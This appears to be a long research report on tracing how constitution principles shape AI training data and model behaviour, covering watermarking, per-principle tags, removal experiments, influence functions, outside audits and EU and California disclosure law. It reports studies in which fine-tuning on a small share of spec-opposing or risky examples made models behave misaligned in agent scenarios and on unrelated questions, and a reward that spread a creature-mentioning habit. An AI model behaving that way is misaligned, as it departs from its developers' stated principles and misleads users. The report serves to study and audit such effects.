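A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's pattern. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, had a 14-billion-parameter model write solutions to maths problems under each of three watermarks, then trained a smaller "student" model on each set. They fed each student its training texts and checked whether its next-token predictions favoured high *R* values. They detected all three watermarks. For TextSeal, their own scheme, the probability of a result that strong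 without a watermark was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The watermarks didn't significantly change how well the students learned maths.

A developer could watermark the text generated from each principle with a separate key. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a similar method for test questions, which uses a secret key to check whether a model has trained on them. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with principles, and the available figures suggest it would be difficult. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports high-confidence detection when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. With 40 equally common principles, each key would mark 2.5% of the generated text, and a smaller share of the full training set if the developer added general data. Keys shared by groups of principles would be easier to detect.

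The keys might work better for restoring lost tags. Individual solutions with the TextSeal watermark gave an average p-value of around 10⁻³³, so a developer who tried 40 keys on one of them could easily tell which fit. Those solutions were long pieces of reasoning, though, and a short or predictable answer such as "about 4.8" allows almost none of the variation in wording that the watermark depends on. The key also has to be in use when the last model writes the text, since a later rewrite without it would weaken the watermark.

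Developers can watermark text after it is generated by having a model rephrase it, but the rephrasing may change what the text says about the principle. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that the test for whether a model was trained on the watermarked text is valid only if the watermark acted on each token separately. Otherwise, a model that was never trained on the text could test positive because it writes like the generator.

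Audio research has gone further. *DualMark* (2025) describes a way to put two marks into training recordings, one identifying the model and one identifying the source of the data, and read both back from the trained model's output. It works because the developers add a term to the training objective that makes the model reproduce the marks. A text version would have to teach a model to mark each reply with the principle behind it, which assumes that each reply has only one principle behind it.

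Even a perfect watermark would provide only a recorded link. Finding a principle's key in a student model would show that the student had trained on text written with that principle in the prompt, but not that the principle had changed the text or the student.

### When the principle acts through a score

In reinforcement learning, a principle may act only through the scores that a judge gives the model's replies. The record therefore has to connect each part of the score to a rule and its version. Suppose the model gives two replies to the question about the church:

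| Criterion | "I don't know, but the parish office might" | "I'm not sure, but most village churches are medieval" |
|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 5 | 3 |
| Gives useful information | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

The totals are equal, so a developer who stored only those couldn't tell that the two principles favoured different replies. With separate scores, the developer can also run a causal test that takes little compute, by removing one criterion and adding up the rest again. Without the first criterion, training would have favoured the second reply. The test covers only this step, because a model trained on different scores would have gone on to write different replies.

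The record should also name the scoring model. In one of Tang and Yen's experiments, the teachers only scored the students' own text, token by token. Granite still avoided harm less often when the risk-accepting teacher scored its text (33.4%) than when the cautious one did (42.5%).

OpenAI's goblin investigation shows how a trait that starts with a reward score can reach a later model. The reward encouraged mentions of goblins and gremlins only when the prompt for the "Nerdy" personality was present. But as these mentions increased in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

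Some of the model's replies from reinforcement learning then became fine-tuning data, which OpenAI thinks reinforced the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI didn't report retraining GPT-5.5 without the fine-tuning examples that contained the words, so it's unclear how much those examples contributed.

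If a fine-tuning example was written without the Nerdy prompt, a record of its prompt would not link it to that personality. The link is the model that wrote the example and the rewards that model had trained on. OpenAI searched for words instead, and found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were part of the same habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words.

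## What can principle tags show about a trained model's behaviour?

A developer can use principle tags to test whether the examples generated from a principle changed a model's behaviour. They train one model on the full dataset and another without the examples tagged with that principle, then compare how the two behave. This tests the later part of Chang and Zhu's chain, from training items to behaviour, one principle at a time.

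### Withholding one principle's examples

Suppose a dataset has 4,000 conversations, 100 of them tagged with the invented principle about admitting ignorance. The developer trains one model on all 4,000 and another on the remaining 3,900, then asks both a few hundred questions that nobody can answer. If the first model admits ignorance 80% of the time and the second 50%, the tagged conversations seem to have raised the rate by 30 percentage points.

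Removing any 100 conversations might have some effect, so the developer also needs a model trained without 100 randomly chosen ones. All the models should train for the same number of steps, and each comparison needs several runs, because training results vary by chance.

Replacing the examples can be more informative than removing them. Removing the 100 conversations also removes 100 questions about obscure facts from the training data. If the developer instead keeps the questions and has the same writing model answer them without the principle in its prompt, the topics stay the same, so any difference in the trained model's behaviour is more clearly due to the principle.

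Both versions assume that the remaining examples don't teach the same principle. If another 200 conversations show the assistant admitting ignorance but don't carry the tag, the second model may still admit ignorance 80% of the time. The developer might then conclude that the tagged examples taught nothing, when either group was enough. To check, the developer can have a judge find the untagged conversations, then train one model without them and another without both groups. If only the model trained without both groups behaves differently, either group was enough to teach the behaviour.

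A judge can't find every substitute, because some examples teach a behaviour without showing it. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits it picked up, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, removed the top 10%, and retrained. This worked clearly better than removing examples at random for only one habit, refusing harmful requests. Removing 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings".

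Training the model on coding problems alone still produced most of the habits, though refusal did not increase at all. The researchers' best guess is that the model had already learned many of these habits as part of an assistant character during midtraining, and that almost any chat data brings that character out. They used a small add-on and a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning data, so full training might give different results. Still, a removal experiment on a principle that most assistants already follow could easily find no effect.

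### Removing documents by clause

Baines and colleagues ran the closest published test of this kind on a written set of principles. They trained models on documents about the Dispatch charter, then on general instructions, and finally on examples of assigning crews to runs. For the control models, they replaced the charter documents with the same amount of general text. All seven clauses that can decide a crew choice appeared in the documents, but only five decided the answer in any of the fine-tuning examples. The other two were the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break on deferrals.

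When every fine-tuning example followed the charter, models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, whether or not they were also trained on the documents. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, chose the right crew in 98% of cases either way. Removing the documents about those five clauses would therefore have no visible effect in this setup, because the fine-tuning examples teach the same thing.

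The two other clauses show more clearly what the documents add. Reading the documents raised correct choices on these clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The models evidently learned something from the documents that they had not learned from fine-tuning, but even GLM still got nearly half of these cases wrong.

The researchers then used the tags to find out which documents mattered. For the two undemonstrated clauses, they replaced the documents that worked through a case with the same number of tokens of general description. The gain shrank "by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but these figures could be either the share of the gain lost or the share kept. GLM's 34-point gain would fall to about 9 points if 0.73 is the share lost, or about 25 if it is the share kept. The replacement was also incomplete, because the charter's tie-breaks overlap.

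A separate test on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 replaced the worked cases for every clause. This time the fine-tuning examples fitted both the charter and the rule of picking the cheapest crew, and the test used cases where the two rules disagree. The control model followed the charter 22% of the time, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 37% with descriptions alone. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on the worked cases.

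The same replacement made almost no difference for documents about choosing the cheapest crew. Models trained on these documents chose the cheapest crew 81% of the time with worked cases and 79% without, compared with 69% for the control. Perhaps a model needs worked cases to learn a procedure with several steps but can learn "pick the lowest total" from a description. If so, a tag that records only the principle omits an important detail, namely whether the training example includes worked cases.

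Removing one clause's examples may also affect other clauses. Without worked cases for two of the seven clauses, Gemma 3 27B followed the other five 64% of the time, compared with 75% when those cases were included. Both figures were measured after fine-tuning on data consistent with both rules. GLM followed the other five 89% of the time without the cases and 90% with them. The Gemma drop may be noise, because each figure comes from one training run and the two runs used different batch settings. Four control versions of Gemma that were not trained on any charter documents scored between 26% and 43% on the same test.

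### Why the number of tagged examples doesn't measure influence

The table shows how often models followed the charter when it conflicted with cost. Some models were fine-tuned only on examples that fit both rules. For the others, the researchers replaced 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that favour a single rule.

| Model | Tokens of charter documents | All examples fit both rules | 2% choose the cheapest crew | 2% follow the charter |
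|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none | 22% | 8% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18% | 7% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 9% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | none | 43% | 10% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 5% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | none | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% | 94% |

The 164 contrary examples overrode between 50 million and 190 million tokens of charter documents. Baines and colleagues put the examples at about 180,000 tokens in total, but they also give totals of 45,000 and 80,000. At 300 to 1,200 tokens each, 164 examples would come to between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, so the 45,000 figure looks wrong. Even using the 180,000 figure, the charter documents were roughly 280 to 1,000 times larger. The model was also trained to produce only the answers in these examples, which are about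 2% of each example, or fewer than 4,000 tokens in all.

Small numbers of examples had equally strong effects in the charter's favour. Gemma 3 12B reached 65% with 164 charter-following examples and no documents, and also with 50 million tokens of documents and none of those examples. For GLM, adding documents beyond 190 million tokens changed almost nothing. So a developer can't estimate a principle's influence by counting the examples or tokens that carry its tag. What the examples demonstrate, when they appear in training and what the other examples leave undecided can all matter more than their number.

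The contrary examples did not always reverse the model's preference. After training on documents about the cheapest crew and then on 164 charter-following examples, GLM still chose the cheapest crew in 46% of cases and followed the charter in 38%. The paper nevertheless describes the preference as reversed in both directions.

The documents made more difference in a more realistic test. Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-32B on material from Li and colleagues' midtraining project, then measured how often it misbehaved in agent scenarios. In a model trained on documents about the spec, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning responses with ones that opposed the spec raised the rate from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate at 2% was 65%. The remaining examples in this test supported the spec, whereas those in Dispatch were neutral, which may be why so few examples could determine the model's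 behaviour there. At 20% opposing responses, even the model trained on the documents reached 67%, about the same as the original model.

Training examples can also make a model less likely to follow a principle they never mention. In another experiment, models were trained on documents about an invented programming language, Python 4, and then fine-tuned on programs that used four of its rules. After fine-tuning, the models used four other rules from the documents less often. GLM applied those other rules 75% of the time before fine-tuning and 50% of the time after 1,024 examples. None of the examples would have carried a tag for those four rules.

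The result of a removal experiment also depends on what the developer measures. The GLM models trained with and without the 164 contrary examples scored nearly the same on a quiz about the charter and endorsed it about equally often in conversation, but they assigned crews very differently. A developer who tested them only by asking questions would have missed the effect.

### Influence functions

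Retraining for every principle takes a lot of compute. With 40 principles and five runs each, a developer would need 200 runs plus the baselines, and testing every pair of principles for substitutes would add 780 more combinations. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a measure of behaviour would change if one training example counted very slightly more.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and each example pushes them in some direction. Some directions make a given behaviour more likely and others less. The influence score measures how well the example's push lines up with the directions that favour the behaviour, after allowing for how firmly the rest of the data holds each parameter in place. In symbols,

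influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the measure of behaviour and *L*(*z*) is the model's error on example *z*. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each parameter, so −∇*L*(*z*) is the example's push. *H* describes how sharply the total training error rises when the parameters move.

An invented model with two parameters shows why *H* matters. Suppose raising the first parameter by one unit increases the behaviour by 2, and raising the second by one unit increases it by 1. An example that pushes the first up by 1 and the second down by 1 seems to increase the behaviour by 2 − 1 = 1. But if the rest of the data constrains the first parameter four times as strongly as the second, the first push has only a quarter of its effect, and the score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Large language models have too many parameters to calculate *H* exactly, so researchers use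 approximations.

The score predicts the effect of a tiny change in the weight of one example. Deleting hundreds of examples is a much larger change, and the remaining examples may make up for the loss. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate the predictions are. The main behaviour it measured was how often a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, which is close to the invented principle.

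They scored the fine-tuning data of four open models with one to seven billion parameters. For each model they picked the 2.5% of examples with the highest scores, which should strengthen the behaviour, and the 2.5% with the lowest, which should weaken it. They then retrained the models after deleting a group, doubling its weight, or rewriting its responses while keeping the users' requests.

Deleting and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after the researchers replaced the selected responses with ones in which the assistant said it couldn't answer.

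| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The scores therefore helped find useful examples, even though they poorly predicted the effect of deleting those examples. The models improved, but they also declined more questions that they could have answered.

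In three of the four models, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples helped most. In one such example, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant compares them anyway. A search for examples tagged with the principle of admitting ignorance would miss this conversation, because no one generated it from that principle. The tagged examples already show the right behaviour, so rewriting them would achieve little.

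A second test, on refusing harmful requests, gave similar results. On one benchmark, OLMo2-7B scored 84% before any change. Doubling the weight of the examples that should strengthen refusal lowered the score to 82%, and doubling the weight of those that should weaken it raised the score to 86%. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the first group to comply with harmful requests, the score fell to 42%, compared with 63% when they rewrote random examples. On another benchmark, though, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the selected ones (to 35% and 33%, respectively).

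Rewriting the training data doesn't always change a model's behaviour either. Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from theirs and retrained, but the model used bold in as many answers as before.

### Checking the scores against recorded sources

Researchers can compare tags, influence scores and real removals only if they have all three for the same data. Bouadi and colleagues had all three for their tabular model, which learns to predict one column of a table from the others. They trained it on 5,000 artificial tasks with logged features. One such feature is a "shortcut", a pattern that predicts the right answer in some of the data but not in general.

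The researchers scored every task for its influence on accuracy across 22 real datasets, removed some tasks, and retrained from scratch with the same number of updates. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one; random guessing scores 0.5. Removing the highest-scoring 5% of tasks lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four runs, and removing the lowest-scoring 5% raised it by 0.003. The highest-scoring tasks therefore mattered more than average, though the effect was small. Removing the top 10% did not lower ROC-AUC more than removing the top 5%.

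The scores were much worse at identifying the logged features. If one task had the feature relevant to a behaviour and another did not, the task with the feature would score higher only 55% to 62% of the time. The method that ranked the most shortcut tasks near the top was also not the one whose selected tasks had the largest effect when removed. A high influence score is therefore weak evidence that an example came from a particular source.

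Tasks with the same logged feature also differed in influence. Removing the highest-scoring shortcut tasks lowered performance on a shortcut test by 0.043, while removing the same number of random shortcut tasks lowered it by 0.016. (Another part of the paper implies a gap of 0.030 instead of 0.027.) Both groups had the same tag, so the tag couldn't have been used to distinguish them.

Like language models, these tabular models learn from large amounts of generated data, and one task can contain several logged features, just as one prompt can contain several principles. But the setting is easier in most other ways. A program written to build a shortcut into a table always does so, while a language model may ignore the principle in its prompt. The tabular model is trained from scratch, so it can't have learned the feature earlier, and it is small enough to retrain many times. The exact figures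 won't carry over to language models, but if scores recover sources this poorly under such favourable conditions, they will probably do no better with overlapping principles.

### Combining tags with influence scores

Tags and scores can still make up for each other's weaknesses. Tags group examples by source but treat them as equally important, while scores rank examples without showing what they have in common. A developer could use tags to select the conversations generated from a principle, then use scores to choose which to inspect or rewrite first. They could also average the scores for each principle. In Bouadi and colleagues' experiment, averages by logged feature were slightly more consistent between runs than scores for single tasks.

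The main objection is that scores often fail to predict the effect of acting on them. Rosser and Lee's results on OLMo are one example. They also ran a test with a known right answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
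|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence scores | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of internal activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal activations | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge model reading the text | 163 | 0% |
| Recorded source | 0 | 0% |

Rosser and Lee eliminated the misalignment by using each example's recorded source to filter the training data, while influence scores did little better than chance. This is a good reason to keep tags, although a judge did just as well without them because risky financial advice is easy to recognise. Conversations generated from neighbouring principles would be harder for a judge to separate. The activation method left more risky examples in the data than influence scores did but resulted in half as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples removed was a poor predictor of the remaining misalignment.

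Computing influence scores for the 25,000 OLMo examples took about two hours on eight high-end processors, and retraining took more time and money overall. A developer with 40 principles could score all the data once, average the scores by tag, and then retrain without the examples tagged with the highest-scoring principles, the lowest-scoring ones, and a few chosen at random. If the retraining results conflict with the scores, the retraining results are better evidence because they show how a model behaves without the examples.

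## Who outside the developer can check the link?

Removal experiments and influence scores require the training data, and grouping the results by principle also requires the tags. Outsiders have only what the developer publishes, which can range from the constitution alone to the whole pipeline.

### Published principles, unpublished data

Anyone can read Claude's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec and test how the models behave. The training examples that link the documents to the behavior are private, apart from a few samples such as the power grid conversation that Kutasov and colleagues published. They picked it at random, which makes it better evidence than a hand-picked example, but readers have to trust them about which part of the constitution was in the prompt that generated it.

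Outside researchers can build their own version of the pipeline. Baines and colleagues did this from public descriptions, and they warn that frontier companies may work differently. Their finding that 164 examples can outweigh millions of tokens of charter documents may therefore not hold for Claude.

Companies can also run experiments on data from outside groups. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose the misaligned one. All the documents came from a dataset by Tice and colleagues, a group outside OpenAI, so anyone with that dataset can read the documents used to train both models at this stage. The dataset doesn't show what OpenAI generates from its own Model Spec, though.

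### What a partly open release allows

Li and colleagues released much of the material from their midtraining study. In September 2026 Baines and colleagues used it to repeat an experiment on how a model's behaviour changes when some of its fine-tuning examples oppose the spec, but they had to rebuild the material that Li and colleagues had not released.

| Component | Released? | What Baines and colleagues did |
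|---|---|---|
| Base models and midtraining add-on | Yes | Reused them |
| 9,963 fine-tuning examples with reasoning | Yes | Reused them |
| Fine-tuning settings and chat format | Yes | Reused them |
| Test for misaligned behaviour | Yes | Reused it |
| Training code | No | Rebuilt it with Axolotl, an open-source training tool |
| 10,000 general instruction examples | No, only a description of the mix | Recreated the mix |
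| Examples that oppose the spec | No, only the prompts for generating them | Generated new ones |

The release also included trained models, so Baines and colleagues could check their measurements before training anything. They measured misaligned behaviour in 47.9% of tests for Qwen2.5-32B with fine-tuning alone, compared with the 48% that Li and colleagues had reported. Baines and colleagues then trained their own Qwen3-32B with midtraining and fine-tuning and got 10.9%, compared with 10.7% for the released model, so the rebuilt training code seems close to the original. Without the released models, they could not have told whether a mismatch came from the test or the training.

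They also found that two charts in the original paper contradict each other. For the midtrained Qwen2.5 model before any opposing examples are added, one chart shows about 50% misaligned behaviour and the other shows 5%. The lower figure is probably right, since the released model scored 3.3% and their own version scored 6%. A model that starts at 50% has little room to get worse, so the higher figure makes midtraining look more resistant to opposing examples than it is. Explaining the 50% figure would probably require the unreleased code and data.

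Baines and colleagues replaced the missing opposing examples by having Claude Opus 4.6 write a response against the spec for each of the 9,963 questions. A judge that voted three times on each response kept 9,199 (92%). This set follows the published method, but its responses are new, so nobody can use it to work out what shaped a particular response in the original set.

Work labeled "code available" may still be missing some of its code. The announcement by Li and colleagues links to code, but Baines and colleagues report that the training code wasn't released.

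*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), by another group, reuses Li and colleagues' released models and evidently the same 9,963 examples, but has a better index of its materials. The index connects every experimental condition to a base model, a trained model, a data manifest, a training recipe, random seeds, test outputs and any caveats, so an outsider can follow the chain from the manifest to the behaviour. The link from the examples back to a principle is much less specific, because the paper says only that Claude Opus wrote them for a "philosophy spec" and doesn't name a passage.

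### A fully open pipeline

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two language models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre. The team released the models with their training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate checkpoints. It also wrote a constitution, the Swiss AI Charter, with 11 articles of three to nine clauses each. Every clause is numbered, which makes the Charter unusually easy to cite. Clause 10.3, for example, concerns unhealthy dependence on the AI.

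The Charter affected the training data in three ways. The fine-tuning mixture includes 226 questions and answers based on it, or about one example in 18,500. For a later stage of training, models wrote some responses in a persona based on the Charter. A judge then used the Charter to score responses to 72,698 controversial prompts.

The judge, Qwen3-32B, had the full Charter in its prompt and rated each response from 1 to 9. The Charter's clauses were numbered to help the judge base its ratings on the text. But the prompt told it to answer with only a number, without thinking or explaining, so the ratings don't show which clause a rating was based on, and an accurate tag can name only the Charter as a whole.

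An outsider could still test the effect of one article, because the judge's prompt is public and its weights are free to download. They would delete, say, Article 10 from the prompt and score the responses again. The score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one. If it gives 7 a probability of 70% and 8 a probability of 30%, the score is

0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3

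This calculation involves no random choice, so the outsider wouldn't need to average over many runs.

A changed score doesn't always change the training, however. The training method ranks each response against ten that the model wrote itself, and the reward is the share of those ten that score no higher. Suppose eight of the ten score 7.3 or less, giving a reward of 0.8. If deleting Article 10 lowers every score by 0.4, the reward stays at 0.8. If two of the eight now score higher than the response, it falls to 0.6. (The team also had the judge compare the five highest-scoring responses in pairs, so a full test would have to repeat that step.)

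This test requires the responses as well as the judge. The Swiss AI Initiative, the project behind Apertus, lists 23 datasets on Hugging Face, but none is identified by name as the Charter-scored responses. An outsider could generate new responses with the public code and models, but they would differ from the originals. The listed fine-tuning mixture has 3.94 million rows, roughly 240,000 fewer than the technical report's count, and only a manifest would show which examples account for the difference.

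The record should also include how the team sorted the prompts. A model classified each prompt as controversial or uncontroversial, and its labels matched human labels 73% of the time. For prompts it labeled uncontroversial, a general reward model scored the responses without using the Charter, but one response to each prompt still came from a model using the Charter persona. The Charter could therefore shape a response without affecting its score. With a controversial prompt, it could affect the score of a response it hadn't shaped.

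Openness can also vary between versions of a model. Apertus 1.5 came out on 14 July 2026. Three days later, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) still listed the code for preparing its post-training text as "soon to come".

### Is generated text easier to audit than web text?

Developers have more experience tracing web pages than generated examples. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues prepared the data for Apertus, they identified the websites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed their pages from older crawls too. They could do this because every page had an address. Similarly, someone who wants to withdraw a principle and delete its examples needs each example to be tagged with the principle that produced it.

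| Question | Web page | Generated example |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Often a named person or organisation | A model, perhaps with several rewriters |
| Where did it come from? | A web address | A prompt and a pipeline |
| What rule was it meant to follow? | Usually none | The principle in the prompt |
| Can an outsider find another copy? | Often, on the site or in an archive | Only if the developer publishes it |
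| Can anyone produce it again under different conditions? | No | Yes, while the model is available |

Generated text may be easier to audit than human text because the developer controls how it is made. The developer can save every prompt and generate an example again without the principle. A blogger can't rewrite an old post as if they had never held one of their beliefs. Records for human text are also often poor. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) cites an audit that found licence information missing for more than 70% of datasets on popular hosting sites.

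One objection is that the developer's control leaves outsiders without independent evidence. They can compare a web page in a training set with the live site or an archived copy, but the only evidence of a generated conversation's source may be the developer's own record. If someone added the tag naming the principle a year later, no evidence outside the company would show it. The model that wrote the conversation may also be private, and its training data may have influenced the text. Generated text is therefore easier than web text for its developer to audit, but harder for outsiders unless the developer publishes the records.

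### What the law requires

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to link training examples to principles.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for this summary, which must cover every stage of training, including alignment. Most companies must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped themselves, ranked by amount of content. Companies must also say whether they used synthetic data, what type it was and which models generated it, but they don't have to disclose the rules or prompts used to generate it.

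The section on synthetic data includes distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, so it should cover a judge's scores and conversations generated from a constitution. It excludes AI used to clean or enrich data, for example by adding metadata, so it would probably exclude a principle tag that a judge adds later. It is less clear whether rewriting a conversation counts as cleaning.

Companies also report the total amount of text only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Adding the 45 million tokens in Lowet and Kurzeja's corpus would not move most totals into a different range.

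The summary for Apertus 1.5 shows how little a company may disclose. Its section on synthetic data has only a tick next to "Yes", although the template also calls for the type of data and the models. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside evaluation, scores the summary at 54% for transparency, mainly because it leaves out details about web crawlers, but scores the answers on synthetic and other data as 100% complete. The technical report on the first Apertus models gave more information, including the names of the five models that wrote responses and the judge's instructions.

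The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether companies have filled in the template correctly, but not whether they trained on a particular work. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

A separate EU duty comes closer to covering principles. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires technical documentation of where the data came from, how the company selected it, and why it made key design choices. For models that pose systemic risks, the documentation must also cover alignment and fine-tuning where applicable. Companies can use the *Model Documentation Form* to meet this duty, and Dastra's copy of the form has a field for the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data". A company that generated conversations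 from a constitution would presumably have to describe its method there.

That is still much less than a link for each example. The form recommends about 200 words on the reasons for design choices, and regulators see the parts meant for them only if they ask. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also exempts qualifying open-source models from these documentation measures, unless the models pose systemic risks. The duty to publish a summary still applies to exempt models.

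California requires less information about synthetic data. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), which has applied since 1 January 2026, lists 12 topics that developers must cover on their websites. One is whether they used synthetic data. They may also explain why they needed it, but they don't have to.

The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition fits artificial patient records modelled on real ones better than conversations generated from a constitution, which don't share the constitution's statistical characteristics, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover them. But the law also requires developers to describe the types of labels in labelled datasets. If principle tags count as labels, a developer who kept them might have to disclose that they exist, but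 not the tags themselves.

xAI, the developer of Grok, has challenged the California law in court. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that a federal judge refused on 4 March to block enforcement against the company while the case continues. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in effect. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and no court has yet settled the constitutional questions.

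### Arguments over disclosure

xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, is too vague, and would force it to reveal trade secrets. It says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

California's reply would be weaker if the law required developers to link examples to principles. A file connecting each example to its principle and prompt would reveal much of the developer's method for generating data, while a high-level summary reveals almost none of it. The European Commission left this kind of detail out of its template to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

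Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits have given developers another incentive to say little about their data. This incentive seems weaker for text that a company's model generated from the company's own constitution, though the model may have learned from copyrighted work.

Orr's main criticism is that the summaries describe what is in a dataset but not why developers chose it or how they made it. For instance, they don't explain how web crawlers decide which pages to collect. More detailed lists of contents wouldn't fix this. Orr also objects that developers write their documentation afterwards, which turns a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story. The Apertus team, for example, went through eight versions of its fine-tuning mixture, but the table in its report shows only the final one.

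A published constitution fills part of this gap because it sets out what the developer wanted, but it doesn't explain the choices made in the pipeline. A reader of Claude's constitution could not guess that Lowet and Kurzeja selected their 40 principles with a particular worry about self-interested AI in mind. Records saved while a pipeline runs can preserve such choices, including ones the developer later abandoned.

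Developers could let others check some of these records without publishing everything. The EU's documentation form already allows confidential disclosure to regulators, who could ask how a company generated its synthetic data. The form calls for a description, though, so a regulator would also need access to the data to check individual examples.

Developers can also be explicit about what they withhold. Nierbeck and Goodyear describe Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project that provides a standard format for provenance records. A developer lists the datasets behind a model, with the number of tokens from each, and marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. The format describes whole datasets, but a developer could register the examples from each principle as a separate dataset. Sourcelume makes such claims easier to check but doesn't establish whether they are true.

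To show that it hadn't added tags later, the developer could publish a hash of the manifest and its principle tags on the day it released a model, while keeping the file private. An auditor who received the file a year later could then confirm that nobody had changed the tags since the release, but not that the tags were right or that the training run had used that file.
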